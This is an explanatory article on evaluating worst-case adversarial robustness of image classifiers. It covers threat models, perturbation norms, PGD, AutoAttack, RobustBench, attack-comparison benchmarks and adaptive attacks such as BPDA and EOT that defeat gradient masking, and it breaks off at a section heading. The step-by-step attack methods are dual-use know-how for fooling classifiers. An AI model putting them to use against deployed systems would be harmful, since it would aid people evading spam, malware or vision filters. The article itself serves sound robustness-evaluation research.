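# Worst-case robustness in machine learning: why it is hard to evaluate, and which tools practitioners lack

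## What worst-case robustness means

Worst-case robustness is a machine learning model's ability to stay correct on the most damaging inputs an opponent can prepare, rather than on typical inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture's pixel values and return a label such as "truck" or "dog". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled correctly, and altered each one so slightly that a person can hardly see the difference. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest in an ordinary image file.

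Szegedy and colleagues found these changes by computer search rather than at random, looking for the smallest one that would produce the label they wanted. They called the changed inputs adversarial examples. The term now covers any input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong.

Research on attacks against classifiers dates back to at least 2004, although it is commonly believed to have begun with deep networks in 2014 (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get spam past a simple filter and leave the message readable. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (published in 2013, online copy dated 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues disguised malicious PDF files by following the gradient, which measures how the classifier's score changes with each input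 value. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

### The attacker and the budget

A claim of robustness must specify the attacker it covers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that otherwise either no experiment can refute the claim or a trivial one can, such as replacing the whole image. Security researchers therefore start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

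An attacker may want any wrong label or a specific one, such as "ostrich". In malware detection, the only error that usually matters is labeling malware as harmless, since attackers gain nothing from having a harmless program flagged.

White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's parameters, and black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access varies: the attacker may see the model's confidence in each label or just the top label, and the number of queries may be limited. Biggio and Roli warn that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model. Anyone attacking an image classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures its developers trained it on. In one of the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker the type of classifier and the list of features, but not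 the parameters or the training data. The attacker trained a substitute on 100 files, labelled by querying the target, and evaded the target only slightly less often than an attacker who knew everything.

Evaluations usually give the attacker white-box access, which includes knowledge of the model's parameters. A model that truly withstands such an attacker also withstands one who doesn't know the parameters, but the reverse doesn't hold. This practice also fits Kerckhoffs' principle, a cryptography rule from 1883 that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows its design.

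What the attacker may change is normally a matter of size. Write x for the original input and x + δ for the altered one. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest δ that the threat model allows, and "largest" depends on the norm, the chosen way of measuring a change. Take an image with just three values and the change δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0):

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, here 0.04.
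- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, here 0.05.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.07.
- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed, here 2.

The most common budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, adopted an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. It adopted an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. These budgets are small enough that no allowed change should alter the correct label of an image.

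Each pixel value can change only slightly, but an image has so many values that nobody can try every allowed combination of changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. With a budget of 8/255, each value can stay the same or move up or down by as many as eight steps, which gives 17 options. A single original therefore has about 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits.

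### Two kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. For N test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a classifier f:

clean accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ ]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true, here when the model is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy puts a maximum in front of it:

robust accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ ]

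The maximum becomes 1 as soon as one allowed change, out of that 3,780-digit number, produces a wrong label. So an input counts as robust only if every allowed change leaves the answer correct. Making no change is also allowed, which is why robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. (Replace the yes-or-no error by the model's loss, a graded measure of how wrong it is, and the same maximum is the quantity that robust training tries to make small.)

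The two figures can differ widely even for models trained to resist attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 such models for CIFAR-10. The most robust has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a measured robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. This means that for roughly 18 pictures in every hundred, the model classifies the original correctly, but a standard set of attacks can make it misclassify the picture with a change too small to matter to a person.

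### Why the average says little about the worst case

Adding random noise to test pictures and counting the errors does not give a good estimate of worst-case robustness. The arithmetic for a linear classifier shows why.

Suppose the classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two labels according to whether the total, the score, is above or below zero. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let ε = 8/255, about 0.0314. A change δ moves the score by Σⱼ wⱼδⱼ, one term per pixel value. An attacker who wants to lower the score can deal with each term separately, moving the value down by ε where the weight is positive and up by ε where it is negative. Every term then pulls in the same direction, and the total shift is

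ε × Σⱼ |wⱼ| = 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each pixel value. Each term is as big as before, but about half of them push the score up and half push it down, and most of the movement cancels. The typical size of what is left (its standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of values:

ε × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

That is about 55 times less. Both changes move every value by ε and differ only in their signs, so they have the same size in every norm listed above.

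If the classifier labels a picture correctly with a score of 0.5, the attacker needs little more than half of the available shift to flip the label. Random noise would have to shift the score by almost 29 standard deviations to do the same. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, puts the chance of that below one in 10 to the power of 179, so a tester who only added random noise to this picture would almost certainly never see an error. The gap widens for larger pictures, because the attacker's shift grows with the number of values and the noise's typical shift grows only with the square root of that number. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, the ratio between the two is about 388.

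The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also tested it. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate under the best attack with ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also conjectured that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. That is harder to establish, but deep networks are certainly also more vulnerable to chosen changes than to random ones. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a small neural network got every picture wrong after adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058, and none wrong after random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even when noise made the digits hardly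 legible, accuracy was still 51%.

How far an attacker can move the score also depends on the norm. Against the same linear classifier, an attacker with the customary ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can move the score by at most 0.28, less than a third of the maximum under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without its norm and budget.

### What a failed attack proves

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the worst allowed change to an input. There is no such formula for a deep network, and Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very small networks, so the running time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with network size. In practice, evaluators have to search for harmful changes using attacks. If an attack finds one allowed change that produces a wrong label, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds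 none, there may be no such change, or the search may have missed it.

This was already visible in the PDF experiments. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' scores, where the gradient is close to zero and a gradient-following attack stops after a few steps. When they added a term that steered the attack towards files resembling legitimate ones, it was far more successful against the same networks.

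Clean accuracy measured on a random sample is as likely to be slightly too high as slightly too low, and a larger sample shrinks the error. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out that robustness measured with an attack can only be overestimated, because the attack can miss failures but can't invent them. Testing on more images doesn't correct this error, which can be large. One defense for ImageNet classifiers showed 75% accuracy against the kind of attack its designers had used, but 0% against a stronger attack that Uesato and colleagues used.

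Attacks therefore give an upper bound on robust accuracy. The lower bound has to come from certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the model's prediction on a given input. Suppose that, out of 10,000 test pictures, attacks produce errors on 2,500 (including those the model gets wrong without an attack), and a proof method certifies correct answers on 6,000. Robust accuracy on that test set is then between 60% and 75%. The remaining 1,500 pictures are unresolved, and stronger attacks or better proof methods could narrow the range by settling some of them.

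The upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy occasionally meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest, so the robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. For most models the two bounds differ, and the published figure is usually the upper one. The 75.28% above is an upper bound, so the true value could be lower, and failed attacks can't rule that out.

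### Why security asks for the worst case

A spam filter that fails on one message in a million works well against ordinary mail, but a spammer who finds that message can send it a million times. An average error rate weighs each failure by how often it comes up by chance, so it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who chooses the input. Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion.

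Not every system needs this standard. The same paper acknowledges that giving up any clean accuracy for robustness may not be worthwhile where attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm. But average performance is the wrong measure when someone stands to gain from a failure.

A modest version of worst-case robustness covers only the inputs in a small norm ball, meaning those within a distance ε of the original. Researchers commonly describe this robustness as necessary but not sufficient. It is not sufficient because real attackers can make larger changes. Carlini and colleagues argue that it is necessary because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. That seems right for an attacker who can set pixel values directly, but less obvious for one who has to hold a printed picture up to a camera. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and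 colleagues (2026) regard robustness to such small changes as a toy problem, but one that is still largely unsolved.

Developers and security incident responders both need answers about worst-case robustness in their daily work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organizations, found that neither group had adequate tools. Developers have to decide before release whether a model will withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet. Incident responders, who investigate and contain attacks on running systems and repair the damage, have to work out what an attacker did to a model that may have shown no sign of malfunction.

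## How attack algorithms search for the worst case, and when they miss it

Attacks on deep networks are search algorithms. Most start with an image that the model classifies correctly and change it a little at a time, using the gradient to find changes that raise the loss. The loss goes up as the model gives the correct label less probability. The most common of these algorithms is projected gradient descent (PGD), which raises the loss despite its name. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) established PGD as the usual test of robustness.

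### Projected gradient descent, step by step

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a PGD attack on one image goes like this:

1. Pick a starting point, either the original image or a random point within the budget.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss for the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel value and keep only its sign: plus if raising the value would raise the loss, minus if lowering it would.
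4. Move every value in the direction of its sign by a fixed step size, α.
5. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value outside the valid pixel range returns to the edge of that range.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Optionally, restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs produces a wrong label.

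In symbols, with L for the loss, y for the correct label and Π for the projection, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) )

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The value may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the sign stays positive, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109, and the projection brings 109 back to 108. The value stays at 108 until the sign changes.

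A single step of size ε from the original image reaches the worst case against a linear classifier. But a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using a typical setup of 20 steps of size ε/4 with three restarts.

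PGD stops improving at a local maximum, a point from which no small step raises the loss, but this may not be the highest point within the budget. The main evidence that it is often high enough comes from Madry and colleagues, who restarted PGD up to 100,000 times from random points. The runs ended at many different local maxima with similar losses and no extreme outliers. This is reassuring for the models they examined, but it is weaker evidence for models in general, because repeated runs will also reach similar losses if the same flaw stops all of them.

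### What each choice can get wrong

The loss can go flat. PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct label. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores, z, one per label. The gradient of the loss is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the wrong labels i.

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every p_i is close to 0, so both parts nearly vanish. With two labels and a 5-point lead for the correct one, the wrong label has a probability of about 0.7%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same, but it raises the lead to 500 points and lowers the wrong label's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't change the input.

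Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defense with this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and an attack using cross-entropy left it at 79.67%, as if it were almost invulnerable. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better. They also proposed a loss that is immune to rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

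DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 scales the loss's numerator and denominator equally, so the factor cancels. An attack using a version of this loss reduced the same defense's accuracy to 41.16%.

The step size matters too. If it is too small, the run ends before the image reaches a point of high loss, and if it is too large, the image jumps back and forth past such points. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last checkpoint. In tests on 43 models with ℓ∞ defenses, Auto-PGD beat the best of six ordinary PGD configurations on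 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss.

On average, the choice of loss seems to have mattered more than the switch from ordinary PGD to Auto-PGD. The strongest ordinary PGD configuration left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with DLR loss. Auto-PGD lowered the first figure by less than one point and the second by about two.

An attack that runs for too few steps can make a model seem more robust than it is. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) re-tested a defense that its designers had evaluated with 10 steps of PGD. On 100 images, robust accuracy was 48% after 10 steps and 0% after 100. But a large number of steps alone doesn't make an attack strong. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few steps when the step size is fixed, so most of the steps in a 1,000-step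 attack may barely increase it.

Finally, a search can start in a bad place, such as a flat region around the original image. Random restarts help, particularly against models trained for robustness, but each restart requires another full run.

### Asking how large a change is needed

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. It looks for an error within a given ε and returns a yes or a "not found". A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that causes an error:

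minimize ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

A common way to find the smallest change that causes an error is to adjust the budget, the maximum size of change allowed, during the search. After a success, the algorithm shrinks the budget towards the size of the change that worked, and after a failure, it expands the budget.

A minimum-norm attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change. If it finds a harmful change of size 5/255, anyone can confirm the error by running the model on the changed image, but a change of size 4/255 might also cause one. Like fixed-budget attacks, minimum-norm attacks can therefore overestimate robustness but cannot underestimate it.

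An attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error needs only one run to measure robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose such an attack on five images finds changes of size 2, 5, 7, 9 and 20, in units of 1/255. At a budget of 8/255, the attack fails on the last two images, so the measured robust accuracy is 40%. At 4/255, it fails on four, so the measured robust accuracy is 80%. A fixed-budget attack has to be run again at each budget to produce the same information.

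### Automatic checks for a failed search

A failed attack and a robust model both produce the same result, an image that keeps its correct label. Pintor and colleagues looked for signs in the attack's own run that would tell them apart. They defined six checks, which a program can compute without anyone's judgment:

| Check | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the derivative of the component responsible with a simple stand-in |
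| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many random variations |
| Silent success | The last point of the run is harmless, but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point instead of the last |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps still brought 1% or more of the run's total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a larger step size |
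| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Choose a different loss |

The third check exposed an error in the PGD implementations of four popular attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). They returned the last point of the run even when it was harmless and an earlier point was adversarial.

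The last check is the most informative because an adversarial example certainly exists when the size of the change is unlimited. An attacker could, for example, replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a truck. If the attack can't find an adversarial example under these conditions, the problem is in its search.

An evaluator starts by running the first two checks on about ten images, since attacking the full set with useless gradients would waste computing time. The evaluator then attacks the full set, applies the next three checks, and turns to the last one if the attack still fails without explanation. Fixing the first four problems is mostly mechanical, but fixing the other two requires someone who understands the defense.

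Pintor and colleagues tried this on seven defenses. When they reproduced the original evaluations, the defenses had between 32% and 95% robust accuracy. At least one check triggered for each defense, and after the repairs none had more than 9% robust accuracy. No check triggered on either of two other evaluations that they considered sound. They had picked most of the seven because other researchers had already shown the evaluations to be wrong, so the experiment shows that the checks catch known mistakes but not how common such mistakes are.

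They also examined six more recent models, most of them from RobustBench, using Auto-PGD. The unconstrained attack failed on all ten sampled images for one model and on two to five of the ten for the others. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all these evaluations are unreliable. Results from ten images per model are a good reason to try another attack, but they are weak evidence of how far the published figures would fall, and Pintor and colleagues did not go on to find lower figures.

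Passing all six checks also doesn't establish anything about the model. Pintor and colleagues compare it to software testing, where a clean run rules out some known bugs. In Durgule's experiments, models with quite different robust accuracy had similar loss curves, and their gradients were similarly steady from step to step, so a search can run smoothly against either a strong or a weak model.

### Combining attacks

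Since different attacks fail for different reasons, evaluators can run several and keep the strongest result for each image. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. Attack A breaks images 1 to 4, so robust accuracy under A alone is 60%. Attack B breaks images 3 to 7, so robust accuracy under B alone is 50%. Together they break images 1 to 7, which lowers robust accuracy to 30%.

The combined figure is lower than either attack's own figure because A and B succeed on partly different images, and an image counts as broken if either attack finds an error. Averaging the two results, to get 55%, therefore doesn't measure the worst case. Croce and colleagues list that kind of averaging among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. Adding an attack to an ensemble can only lower the measured robust accuracy or leave it unchanged.

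AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is the best-known ensemble. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards each of nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also aimed at nine wrong labels.
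- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps, and the user has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein designed it this way because they had noticed that even papers trying to follow the published advice on evaluation could evaluate defenses incorrectly. They blamed the need to adjust attacks by hand for every new defense.

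AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for 48 of 49 published deterministic models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One handwritten-digit model fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. For most of the others, the drop was only a few points, but that is enough to reorder a ranking. The one exception was a model originally tested using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of that result with much less computation.

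No single part would have been enough. On one defense, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% robust accuracy, while two other parts left zero. On another, the four parts left 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, and together they left 18.50%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the best of the four there, which is a typical sign of gradient masking, where a defense spoils the gradients without removing the adversarial examples. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable part, within 12 points of the best of the four on every model. But DLR attacks can fail too. Against one defense that Pintor and colleagues tested, an untargeted DLR attack left 20% robust accuracy and cross-entropy left 2%, because the denominator of the DLR loss had become extremely small.

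For one digit classifier in the study, a proof limits how much AutoAttack could have missed. The classifier's robust accuracy is proven to be at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack's upper bound was 93.96%, so the attack missed at most 0.64 percentage points. We can't infer much from this one small-image model about larger models, for which nobody has such tight proofs.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack, and this seems the right way to use it. Failure is conclusive because the attack produces adversarial examples that can be inspected, but a model that passes has only withstood four fixed procedures that the model's designers could study in advance.

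### How RobustBench uses AutoAttack

RobustBench runs the four parts in order, and each part attacks only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. This gives the same result as running all four on every image and saves a lot of time on weak models. The maintainers run the test themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. In July 2026, Bunzel still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness.

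A fixed test is meaningful only for models on which its attacks have a fair chance of working. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such features often hinder standard attacks without making the model much more robust. They concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and they intend to relax them if reliable standard tests for those models appear.

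The leaderboard has two further features for cases where AutoAttack misses adversarial examples. Anyone may submit the results of another attack, and if the robust accuracy is lower, the leaderboard shows it in a separate column as the best known value. The leaderboard also shows an automatic warning when, according to Pintor and colleagues, Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks, since a random search shouldn't beat one that can follow the gradient. They point out that the warning can't catch every flawed evaluation, because random search is a weak way of finding adversarial examples and may fail too.

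### Measuring the attacks

AutoAttack's designers used their own judgment to choose which attacks to combine. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead uses an algorithm to assemble an ensemble from the same component attacks. Automating the choice still doesn't establish how good any attack or ensemble is compared with what others can find.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Every attack had the same limit of 2,000 queries per image, with each run of the model and each gradient computation counted as one query. Without such a limit, an attack can look better than others just by using more computation.

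Cinà and colleagues scored attacks on the robustness curve, ρ(ε), which shows the robust accuracy at every budget ε. The curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as the budget grows. A stronger attack produces a lower curve. To get a reference, they took the smallest harmful change that any attack in the pool had found for each image and drew the curve from those. This is the ten-image calculation with distances instead of yes-or-no results. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting curve the attack frontier.

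The optimality index measures how close an attack a comes to the frontier on a given model:

optimality(a) = ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under a's curve ) / ( ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier )

Here ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀. The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds, because accuracy then stays at its clean value, ρ(0). Suppose the clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, so the product is 0.09. If the area under the frontier is 0.030 and the area under the attack's curve is 0.036, the optimality is (0.09 − 0.036)/(0.09 − 0.030) = 0.054/0.060, or 90%. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%, and one that never succeeds scores zero.

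None of the 102 attack implementations reached an average of 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best scores ranged from 92.9% under the ℓ2 norm to 98.4% under ℓ0. Even the best attack therefore missed smaller changes that another attack in the pool had found.

More worryingly for anyone who runs downloaded attack code, the same attack could perform very differently depending on the implementation. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library about 26%. The ART version made five random restarts by default, compared with one in the original, and used up its queries before trying smaller budgets. With unlimited queries, the extra restarts might have helped. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original code scored only 39.1%, against 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different losses by default,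 cross-entropy in the original and DLR in AdvLib. One attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ2 even with no limit on the size of the change, a failure that the unconstrained check above is designed to detect.

### Adversarial Frontiers

Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) used the optimality index to build ensembles, aiming to get as close to the frontier as possible for a given number of queries. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, with variants that restart from random points or aim at particular wrong labels. The algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack brings the largest gain in optimality per query. It stops when it reaches the query limit or no attack improves optimality further. This produced three ensembles for each norm, with 4,000,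 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a user can start with the smallest and continue later.

They built the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. This table gives the number of held-out models on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Norm | Optimality over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at the standard budget |
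|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The result is strongest for ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard budget on all 13 models. For one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble, so nearly a quarter of the images that withstood AutoAttack were vulnerable within the same budget.

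For ℓ∞, the norm that most defenses in the study target, the case for replacing AutoAttack is weak. At the standard budget, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13 models, and by 0.2 points on average over all 13. It also used fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 per image across models, compared with 12,000 for the largest ensemble. Scionis and colleagues rightly note that this comparison favours AutoAttack, because they built their ensembles for the whole curve. The whole-curve comparison has a weakness that favours the ensembles. AutoAttack gives results for only one budget at a time, so they ran it at about ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the results. Most of the differences in optimality under ℓ∞ are a few tenths of a percentage point, which is too small to support strong conclusions.

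When Scionis and colleagues ranked the defenses with AutoAttack at ten budgets, the order changed a great deal. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by five or more places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. This matters for reading leaderboards because a model can lead at the standard budget and fall behind at a slightly different one, and the choice of 0.5 or 8/255 as the standard is largely conventional.

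Some of this reordering is unsurprising, because a robustness ranking at a budget of zero is just a ranking by clean accuracy, and there is no reason to expect the same order at larger budgets. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order beyond the standard budget, which suggests that most of the reordering under ℓ∞ happens at smaller budgets. Because rankings can change with the budget, it helps to compare models' robust accuracy curves over the range of budgets that the threat model allows.

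To avoid picking a single budget ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index, a single score that compares the area under a model's curve with the best that any model in the pool achieved for each image. But the area weights every budget equally, including those that may be irrelevant to the application, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them. The score also depends heavily on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

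Scionis and colleagues also describe a shortcut for comparing two models. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, a developer can reject the new one, because further queries can only lower its curve. This saves two-thirds of the queries. But both curves are upper bounds, and the established model's may also be too high, so an attack outside these ensembles could still reverse the order.

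The same limit applies to the frontier, which is the best result from a known pool of attacks. An ensemble with 99.5% optimality comes very close to that result, but the true worst case may lie well below both. The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only gradient-based attacks with full access to the model, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't properly evaluate defenses that mask their gradients. If all the attacks get stuck in the same way against such a defense, the frontier will be too high, and the attacks that produced it will still score close to 100%.

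## Attacks tailored to a defense, and the record of broken defenses

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients unreliable, so PGD and the attacks derived from it, which follow those gradients, can fail even against models that are not robust. Evaluators therefore need adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Three studies from 2017 to 2020 used adaptive attacks on a total of 32 defenses, and only two were as robust as their designers had claimed.

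### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three forms of gradient masking, each with its own remedy:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. The defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or its arithmetic is numerically unstable. The remedy is to calculate the gradient as if that step were a similar but smooth function.
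- Stochastic gradients differ from run to run because the defense makes random choices. The remedy is to average the gradient over many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. They often come from defenses that run a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. The remedy is a change of variables that lets the attacker search without going through the loop.

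A simple example is a defense that rounds every pixel value to the nearest of four levels, 0, 85, 170 and 255, before the image reaches the classifier. The rounding is meant to erase small changes. Values of 100 and 108 both become 85, so an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 seems to achieve nothing.

If g is the rounding and f is the classifier, the gradient of f(g(x)) is the gradient of f at the rounded picture, multiplied by the derivative of g. Since g is flat except at its jumps, its derivative is zero everywhere else, and so is the product. PGD therefore never leaves its starting point, and the model looks perfectly robust.

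The harmful changes still exist, though. A value of 125 rounds to 85 and a value of 129 rounds to 170, so a change of 4 turns into a change of 85. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255, an attacker with a budget of 8 can push about 9.4% of them across a jump in any given direction. In a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 288 of the 3,072 values. Now take the linear classifier from the first section, with weights of size 0.01 and pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the 288 values moves by 85/255, or one third, and the score shifts by

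288 × 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.96

This is the same shift as without rounding, because rounding cancels most of the attacker's changes and magnifies the rest, and for this classifier the two effects balance out.

To find these changes, the attacker uses the fact that g(x) is roughly equal to x. The model runs with the real rounding, but the gradient calculation treats g as if it left the picture unchanged, which gives it a derivative of 1:

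∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

For the linear classifier, this gives the correct sign for every pixel value. PGD moves each value by 8 in the direction that helps the attack, and the 288 values near a jump cross it. Athalye and colleagues call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). With a deep network, the gradient is only approximately right, so the attack usually needs more steps. The forward pass still has to use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in there too, the attack became many times weaker against one defense and useless against another.

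For random defenses, the averaging method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). With r for the random choices and n for the number of runs, the attack follows

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇ f_rᵢ(x)

Suppose the gradient for one pixel value averages +1 but varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5. If the variation is normally distributed, a single run gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 runs raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

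The change of variables suits defenses that clean up a picture by searching for a similar one that a generative model could produce. The attacker writes the picture as x = h(z), where h only yields pictures that the clean-up leaves alone, and searches over z instead of x. The clean-up then has no effect and can be left out of the gradient calculation. Against Defense-GAN, a defense of this kind for handwritten digits, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that a perfect clean-up would have left unchanged, but the real, imperfect clean-up altered them. They therefore switched to BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

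### The record from 2017 to 2020

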